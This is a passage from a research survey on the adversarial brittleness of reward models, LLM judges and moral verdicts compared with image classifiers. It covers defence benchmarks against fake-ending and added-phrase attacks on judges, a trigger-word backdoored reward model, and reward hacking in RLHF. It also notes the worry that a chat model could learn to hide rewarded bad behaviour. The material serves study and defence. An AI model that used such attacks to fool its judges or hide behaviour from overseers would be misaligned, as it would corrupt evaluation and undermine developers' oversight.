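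Restricting the kind of edit helps, but someone then has to decide which edits are harmless. *CluCERT* gives the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change whether a language model considers the sentence positive. The example is meant to show that the model is fragile, but "polite" is weaker praise, and a reader might reasonably notice the difference. Allowing only appended text is no safer in principle, because even a short addition, such as a narrator's "I was lying", can be a good reason to change the verdict.

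Small pixel changes don't have this problem, even when the question is about value, because the picture still shows the same thing. So certificates carry over best to the part of a multimodal model that handles perception. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view for technical reasons. It says that certificates apply most naturally to individual perception components, and that it remains difficult to give guarantees for a whole system that combines text and images, writes replies and follows instructions.

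### Detecting and cleaning attacked answers

A developer can try to catch or disrupt attacks before they reach a model, instead of making the model itself robust. In vision, diffusion purification works this way. For text, re-tokenization splits words into different pieces than usual, which may break an attack that depends on particular tokens. Filters can also reject suspicious answers. Some use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and others ask an LLM whether the answer contains an attack.

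Li and colleagues tested eight defences in RobustJudge, all on machine translation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time on average. For filters, "usefulness kept" is the share of harmless answers they accept, and for the other defences it is how well the judge preserves its normal scores.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success left | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenization | Splits words differently | 16.79% | 29.67% |
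| Windowed perplexity | Rejects answers with a surprising passage | 21.68% | 40.00% |
| LLM detector | Asks an LLM to spot attacks | 27.33% | 66.67% |
| Perplexity | Rejects surprising answers | 27.71% | 43.33% |
| Structured format (StruQ) | Separates instructions from answers | 59.81% | 84.10% |
| Delimiters | Marks where the answer begins and ends | 61.10% | 93.40% |
| Added instruction | Warns the judge about attacks | 61.79% | 92.97% |
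| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the answer | 63.81% | 92.20% |

The defences that stopped many attacks also badly damaged normal judging. Delimiters, added instructions and the sandwich defence kept the judge useful but did not reduce attacks. The structured format reduced them by 6.5 points from its own, higher baseline. These four defences try to keep the judge from confusing data with instructions, so they have no real counterpart in vision.

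Li and colleagues combine the two measures by averaging the remaining attack success and the lost usefulness. The LLM detector scores best of the eight defences, at 30.3% (lower is better). But a judge with no defence loses no usefulness and would score 29.9%, so none of the defences is better than doing nothing on this measure. The equal weighting is arbitrary, though, and the people running a leaderboard with many cheats might willingly hold back a third of honest entries for a second look. Results also varied a lot between languages. The detector's usefulness had a standard deviation of 30 points across the six translation directions.

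The figures for remaining attacks are probably too low for a determined attacker, because Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence they face. Many image defences failed against such attackers, and Delattre and colleagues cite evidence that several defences against prompt injection are also weaker against them. For example, an attacker could search for an answer that fools both the judge and the LLM detector.

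Improving the judge's prompt may take fewer resources than adding a filter. Li and colleagues divided judging prompts into six components, such as the judge's role and the criteria. They tried alternatives for one component at a time and kept the version that best resisted a fake-ending attack. They did this tuning on one judge, OpenChat-3.5, and one language pair. Compared with the original prompt, the tuned prompt cut the average failure rate over three attacks from 61.7% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B and from 15.4% to 3.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 2.1% to 6.1% on OpenChat-3.5. A tuned prompt therefore has to be tested again on each judge.

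### Ensembles and internal features

Attacks on reward models and LLM judges often fail to transfer from one model to another, so ensembles should help defend against them. If each judge has its own weaknesses, an attacker has to find a text that fools most of them. *CluCERT*, for example, combines the answers of several language models by majority vote.

How much combining judges helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. In the jailbreak study that checked automated judges against people, combining them failed because they tended to be wrong about the same replies. The evidence that attacks transfer weakly also comes from attacks aimed at one model. Elsayed and colleagues built images that fooled ten networks at once, and an attacker who can query several judges could likewise optimize against their combined score.

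Another approach corrects the model's internal activity instead of the text. It borrows from vision the idea that fragile models rely on features that predict the right answer in training but break under small changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* compares two ways of using a sparse autoencoder to deal with such features. Steering finds the features that attacks activate most and suppresses them for every response. Residual correction leaves the reward model's calculation unchanged and adds a learned adjustment, based on all the features, to the final score.

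The table gives results on Anthropic's harmlessness data. "Restored" is the share of flipped rankings that the method corrected, and "kept" is the share of correct rankings on unattacked pairs that stayed correct.

| Reward model and attack | Steering: restored | Steering: kept | Correction: restored | Correction: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrases | 29.5% | 85.8% | 20.5% | 93.8% |
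| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B, added phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, paraphrases | 44.0% | 76.8% | 33.3% | 93.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, added phrases | 60.5% | 74.8% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| Beaver-7B, paraphrases | 25.5% | 92.3% | 65.3% | 85.2% |
| Beaver-7B, added phrases | 39.3% | 91.4% | 100.0% | 86.8% |

Correction worked well against added phrases, which leave an obvious trace, but much less well against paraphrases on the two Skywork models. Steering did best on a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences whenever a trigger word appears. On that model, steering restored 95.1% of the rankings that the trigger had flipped, compared with 21.3% for correction.

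Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On the Llama-based model, correction for paraphrases restores 20.5% of flipped rankings but spoils 6.2% of good ones. Among pairs that the model originally ranked correctly, it therefore restores more rankings than it spoils only if attackers have flipped more than about 23% of them. For added phrases, the threshold is below 5%. The correction may do less net harm than this, since it could also fix some of the model's ordinary mistakes, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 87% in both cases.

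A reward model's internal activity can also support a certificate, but one that covers changes to the model's final layer rather than edits to the text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates how far that layer could change before training would start to discourage a response it now encourages, or the reverse. If this margin is small, a slightly different reward model would have reversed that effect. The proof does not cover noise added to the text's embeddings, so the researchers tested whether the margin also predicts stability under such noise, using a 1-billion-parameter reward model and eight responses to each of 500 prompts.

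## Arguments about which kind of judgment is more brittle

A judgment is brittle if a small or irrelevant change to the input can make it wrong. Attacks have shown that image classifiers, reward models, LLM judges and chat models giving moral verdicts can all be brittle. These attacks don't show which kind of judgment is more brittle, because the attackers had different capabilities and the studies measured success differently. There are arguments that value judgments are more brittle than perceptual ones, that they are equally brittle, and that they are less brittle. There is also an argument that the question can't be answered yet.

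### Unclear targets and free text

The argument that value judgments are more brittle has three premises:

1. People nearly always agree about what a picture shows, but often disagree about which reply is better or who was at fault.
2. A model trained on inconsistent labels learns a vague boundary between good and bad, so many inputs lie close to it and a weak push can move them across.
3. An attacker who writes text can add or reword as much as they like, whereas the usual attacker against an image classifier can only change each colour value by a few steps.

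Some evidence fits this argument. Edits flipped moral verdicts most often on stories where a model's verdicts already varied, and Li and colleagues found that LLM judges were easier to attack when they judged summaries than when they judged mathematics.

However, vague boundaries produce flips mainly in cases where it is hard to call a flip a mistake. Severe brittleness also occurs where the correct answer is clear. For example, Qwen2.5-72B usually accepted a blank space as a correct answer to primary-school arithmetic questions.

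The attacker's freedom comes from the question being asked in words, so a factual question gives an attacker as much freedom as a moral one. In Kim and Flanigan's test, unsupported notes overturned nearly as many first answers to factual questions as to moral ones.

### The same kind of network

The argument for equal brittleness is that image classifiers and reward models are both deep networks trained by gradient descent on human labels. If adversarial inputs are a by-product of building models this way, as the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues implies, it should make little difference whether a model judges images or values.

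The tests by Tamber and colleagues offer some support for the view that the two kinds of judgment are similarly brittle. A relevance-scoring model judges whether a passage is about a query, which is closer to perception than to evaluation. Crude edits succeeded in more than 90% of cases against both this kind of model and a reward model, neither of which had adversarial training. However, both rates are so close to the maximum that a real difference in robustness could be hidden, and the two attacks had different criteria for success.

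The premise that the method is to blame is also doubtful. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that suggests the cause is in the data. They trained networks only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class it had been altered to suggest. The networks still classified new, unaltered photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the class, although people cannot see them. When the team removed such patterns from the training images, networks became less vulnerable but also less accurate.

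If this explanation is right, brittleness depends on how many useful but fragile patterns a dataset contains. Human preference data have their own patterns, such as length and formatting. There is no reason to expect animal photographs and chatbot comparisons to contain the same number of these patterns.

### Verdicts that rest on meaning

Value judgments might instead be less brittle than perception. A verdict on a quarrel depends on what happened, which can be described in many ways. Language models are good at recognizing when two wordings mean the same thing, so rewording a description without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. An image classifier, by contrast, has to work from raw pixels.

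Value judgments also tend to be coarse, which gives them some protection, because a misreading affects the verdict only if it crosses the line between good and bad. A model that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel has misperceived the picture but will still judge it harmless.

In the Reddit study, surface edits flipped few more moral verdicts than chance could explain. But nobody had searched for edits that would flip verdicts, and image classifiers and reward models also resist random changes far better than optimized ones. Coarse verdicts offer little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can choose a misreading that changes the verdict. The attack on image safety judges, for example, aimed to make harmful pictures look like harmless scenes.

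The argument may still hold for ordinary use, where nobody is searching for adversarial inputs. Even there, retelling the Reddit stories from another point of view flipped about a quarter of the verdicts.

### No common measure of distance

One judgment is more brittle than another if a smaller change can overturn it. Comparing the two kinds of judgment therefore requires a measure of size that applies to both, and there is no standard for converting pixel steps into edited words. Tests by Scionis and colleagues showed that even for images alone, the choice of measure can change the result. On this view, the comparison has no answer until someone chooses a measure.

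Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Emeralds examined before that date support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well, so the observations alone don't show which similarity will continue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that tracks useful properties. Buckner suggests that neural networks may have a different sense of similarity that also predicts well. Two pictures that look identical to a person could then differ in a way that is informative to a network.

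For value judgments, people dispute which differences count, so any measure of distance between two dilemmas takes a side.

A measure also has to take account of the direction of a change as well as its size. One participant in an online debate about human values sketched a simple model of this. Let $u(w)$ be the value of a state of the world $w$, and let $w^*$ be the best state. For a small change $\delta$,

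$$u(w^* + \delta) \approx u(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $u$. In directions where the curvature is close to zero, a change costs almost nothing. In directions where it is strongly negative, a change of the same length costs a great deal. Values can therefore be robust to one set of changes and fragile to another.

With a multimodal judge, researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the input and the perturbation budget the same and changing only the question. Another way is to measure the attacker's effort in queries or computing time, which applies to both images and text. But effort depends on how good the known attacks are. Researchers have been improving attacks on image classifiers since 2013, whereas most of the attacks on reward models described here date from 2025 or later. A ranking by effort might change as the newer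 attacks improve.

### Fragile values and missing noses

An older dispute concerns how close an AI's learned values must be to human values. In 2009, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one component could ruin the outcome. A powerful AI that valued good experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect experience.

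Katja Grace challenged Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, and Grace argues that they are little evidence about the effects of small errors. The same reasoning would make human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Machine learning makes small errors everywhere instead of leaving something out, and more data makes those errors smaller. People's values also differ, so some difference in values must be tolerable. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training, since its real goals could be almost anything.

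Critics replied that producing typical faces is the wrong test. An AI that plans using a learned measure of value will look for the plan with the highest score, and the image that a face recognizer scores highest may not look like a face at all. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to judge essays more than a supply of typical ones.

Grace's defenders pointed out that modern image generators combine a recognizer with a model of what realistic images look like, rather than simply maximizing the recognizer's score, and that an AI could choose among realistic plans in a similar way. The critics answered that this works by keeping the results typical, so it would also exclude plans much better than anything in the training data. Developers face the same trade-off when they set the KL penalty in RLHF.

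The two sides may partly disagree about what "close" means. Suppose that a learned score $\hat{u}$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true value $u$ for every possible option. Let $\hat{x}$ be the option with the highest score and $x^*$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$u(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{x}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \hat{u}(x^*) - \epsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\epsilon$$

so choosing by the score never costs more than $2\epsilon$, however hard the AI searches. If learned values are close in this sense, Grace is right that they need not be nearly perfect. But ordinary training only keeps the average error small on familiar inputs. This leaves room for enormous errors on rare inputs, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. The reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers is an example.

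Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network was almost perfectly accurate and still had such errors. The network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. The boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid,

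$$\sum_i a_i x_i^2 = 1$$

where $x_i$ are the coordinates of the point and $a_i$ are numbers the network had learned. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average of the $a_i$ times the radius squared. The answer is then right as long as that average lies between about 0.59 (which is $1/1.3^2$) and 1. An attacker can instead pick a point that lies along a single axis, and then only one $a_i$ matters. In the trained network, most of the axes were wrong, so mistakes existed even though random sampling hardly ever found them. The correct answer in this task is completely clear, which is more evidence that brittleness doesn't require a vague target.

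Davis accepts that current methods are unlikely to leave out one component of value. The remaining worry is that an AI could take a measure of value that is right on natural inputs and use it to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones. Davis therefore thinks disagreements about AI risk may depend on how robust machine learning is, and quotes a 2018 exchange on the subject. Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would always leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and that more computing power would not remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work if networks were large enough and had enough data.

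Davis cautiously leans towards Christiano because of a study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then searched for changes to pictures that would alter the classifiers' answers. The changes had a length of up to 30, whereas two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. When people saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, their answers changed too. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. So some of the small changes that the robust classifiers were still vulnerable to also altered what people saw.

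The later study by Reznik and colleagues is less encouraging, because robust networks often disagreed with people about images that people sorted consistently. A commenter on Davis's essay also doubts that adversarial training could extend to values. The method requires a list of permitted changes and a correct label for each altered input. Nobody can list everything a very capable AI might do to the world, and people might misjudge some of the outcomes.

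Optimists in the online debate argue that photographs alone don't contain enough information to teach a model human concepts. They expect that a model that could also touch and hear things, act on them and watch the results would learn which differences matter, and would end up with much the same concept of a tree as a person has.

Their opponents accepted this for trees but not for values, which people agree about far less. Values also apply to situations that never occur, so no recording of the world can fully show them, and a model can predict the world quite well without them. Nor does anyone know how to check that a model's sense of similarity matches a person's. The optimists answered that they were predicting what would probably happen and had not claimed that anyone could verify it. The opponents considered a system that nobody can verify useless for safety, much as an engineer would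 not approve a record-breaking bridge just because earlier bridges had stood.

Some participants thought both sides of the dispute overlooked the main danger. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI will learn what people value in any case, but may not act on that knowledge.

### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A Go program has to evaluate positions, but fixed rules determine who wins, so there is no dispute about values. An attacker can only make legal moves. If vague targets and free text were the main causes of brittleness, a very strong Go program should be hard to fool.

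KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it plays far better than any human. Its neural network learned to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning by playing games against itself. Before each move, the program uses the network to examine many possible continuations.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. The first version learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

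The researchers then added a rule that prevented this trick and trained another adversary. The new adversary learned to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group, which the researchers call a cyclic attack. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it looked further ahead, examining 10 million positions per move. Yet the adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

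Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of its training games from hand-made positions that show the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

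The table shows how often adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | Adversary | Positions the program examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
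| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
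| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on hand-made positions stopped the original adversary from winning any games. But after more training, which took only 8% as much compute as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The "gift" attack was a new kind of trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

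In each of the nine rounds, the new version of KataGo soon beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, but the next adversary usually found another variation. People can hardly tell these variations apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and finding attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining vulnerability.

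The Go results show that severe brittleness can occur without disputed values or free text. Either could still make the brittleness worse, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

Go may not test evaluation alone, though. KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local method to tell whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. If so, the network represents the board incorrectly and then evaluates that representation correctly. The developer blamed the network's convolutional design. The vision transformer's losses count against that part of the explanation, but the network may still be misreading the board for another reason.

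### When brittleness matters

Gilmer and colleagues note that Goodhart's law also applies to judges that are not neural networks. Hand-written rules can be fooled, and camouflage or disguise can fool people. This suggests that the harm from a brittle judgment depends on how hard someone or something optimizes against it. A reward model faces little optimization pressure when a company uses it only to sort old customer conversations, but a great deal when it is used as a training target.

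Whether attackers or defenders move first also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that defenders can collect examples and train on them if attackers must settle on a method first, but attackers can adapt to the defense if defenders must go first.

This bears on a dispute about whether repeated human feedback can repair a weak reward model. Optimists argue that a reward model only has to be right about the responses that the chat model currently writes, not about every possible text. If training begins to favour bad responses, annotators will mark them down, and the corrected reward model will allow some further progress before the next problem. On this view, a fragile reward model just requires more labels, and larger models seem to need fewer of them. Optimists also expect such failures to appear early and do little damage beyond worse replies, so companies have a commercial reason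 to fix them.

Pessimists doubt that people can label fast enough to correct a reward model's errors. If the model doesn't generalize from corrections, annotators may have to correct nearly every kind of error separately, and the number of labels could grow exponentially. Deliberate adversarial training hasn't made models fully robust, so there is little reason to expect more from feedback that works as adversarial training only incidentally. Training a chat model to outperform people may also take many more steps than current training. Pessimists worry that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour could do lasting harm if later corrections teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

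The evidence so far indicates that new feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. In the nine rounds of Go training, the adversary usually found a new weakness. This result is less discouraging for reward models, because a reward model only has to withstand the chat model it is training, whereas a Go program has to face new opponents after its training ends. An LLM judge on a public leaderboard is in the Go program's position, because anyone can submit an answer designed to fool it.

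One pessimist proposed a stricter form of feedback. After a stretch of training, people label the chat model's responses and developers retrain the reward model. The developers then return the chat model to its earlier state and repeat the stretch with the corrected rewards, so the chat model doesn't keep anything it learned from the reward model's mistakes. This would need many more labels than ordinary feedback, and the number of extra labels would measure how fragile the reward model is.

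The alignment researcher Alex Turner questions whether a safe AI needs a robust judge of outcomes. Turner claims that values can guide an agent's decisions without the agent trying to maximize them. For example, someone who cares about their relationship might well be misled if they came across the situation that most strongly triggered their feeling of having a good one, but their values give them no reason to search for that situation. An AI with values of this kind could likewise have exploitable weaknesses without ever looking for them.

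Turner's argument doesn't fit how developers use reward models today, though it may describe an AI that someone could build. Both RLHF and picking the best of many responses search for high scores. The argument also covers only weaknesses that the AI would have to find for itself. A seller can put a misleading picture on the page for a shopping agent, as in Seip and Hein's experiment, without the agent having to look for one.
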